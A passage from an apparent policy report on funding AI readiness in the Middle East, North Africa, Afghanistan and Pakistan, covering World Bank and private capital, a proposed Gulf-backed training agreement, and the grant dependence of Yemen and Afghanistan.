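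The World Bank can provide some of the money. In October it launched its first digital strategy, which combines its public lending with private investment to make internet access cheaper, according to TradeArabia's *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand access, create Jobs* (2026). The World Bank's *Jobs, Small AI, and Private Capital* (2026) highlights $112 billion in private capital from that month's annual meetings. Those meetings covered the whole developing world and many non-digital industries, so MENAAP's share for AI readiness is likely to be small.

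Gulf money is another possible source of funding. The Economic Research Forum column proposes a voluntary agreement between governments, starting with two or three projects that link finance from rich countries to training centres and firms in countries with more workers. The agreement would also publish comparable data on AI and jobs, and make it easier for engineers to work abroad for a time and then return. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could afford projects of this size even now, and they would gain from having more people who can build Arabic tools, though they may still prefer to hire those engineers directly.

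None of this helps Yemen or Afghanistan much. Their governments can hardly borrow and few private investors will go there, so they depend on grants. A solar panel for a clinic is worth paying for even if the nurse never uses AI, but food has to come first where children are going hungry.
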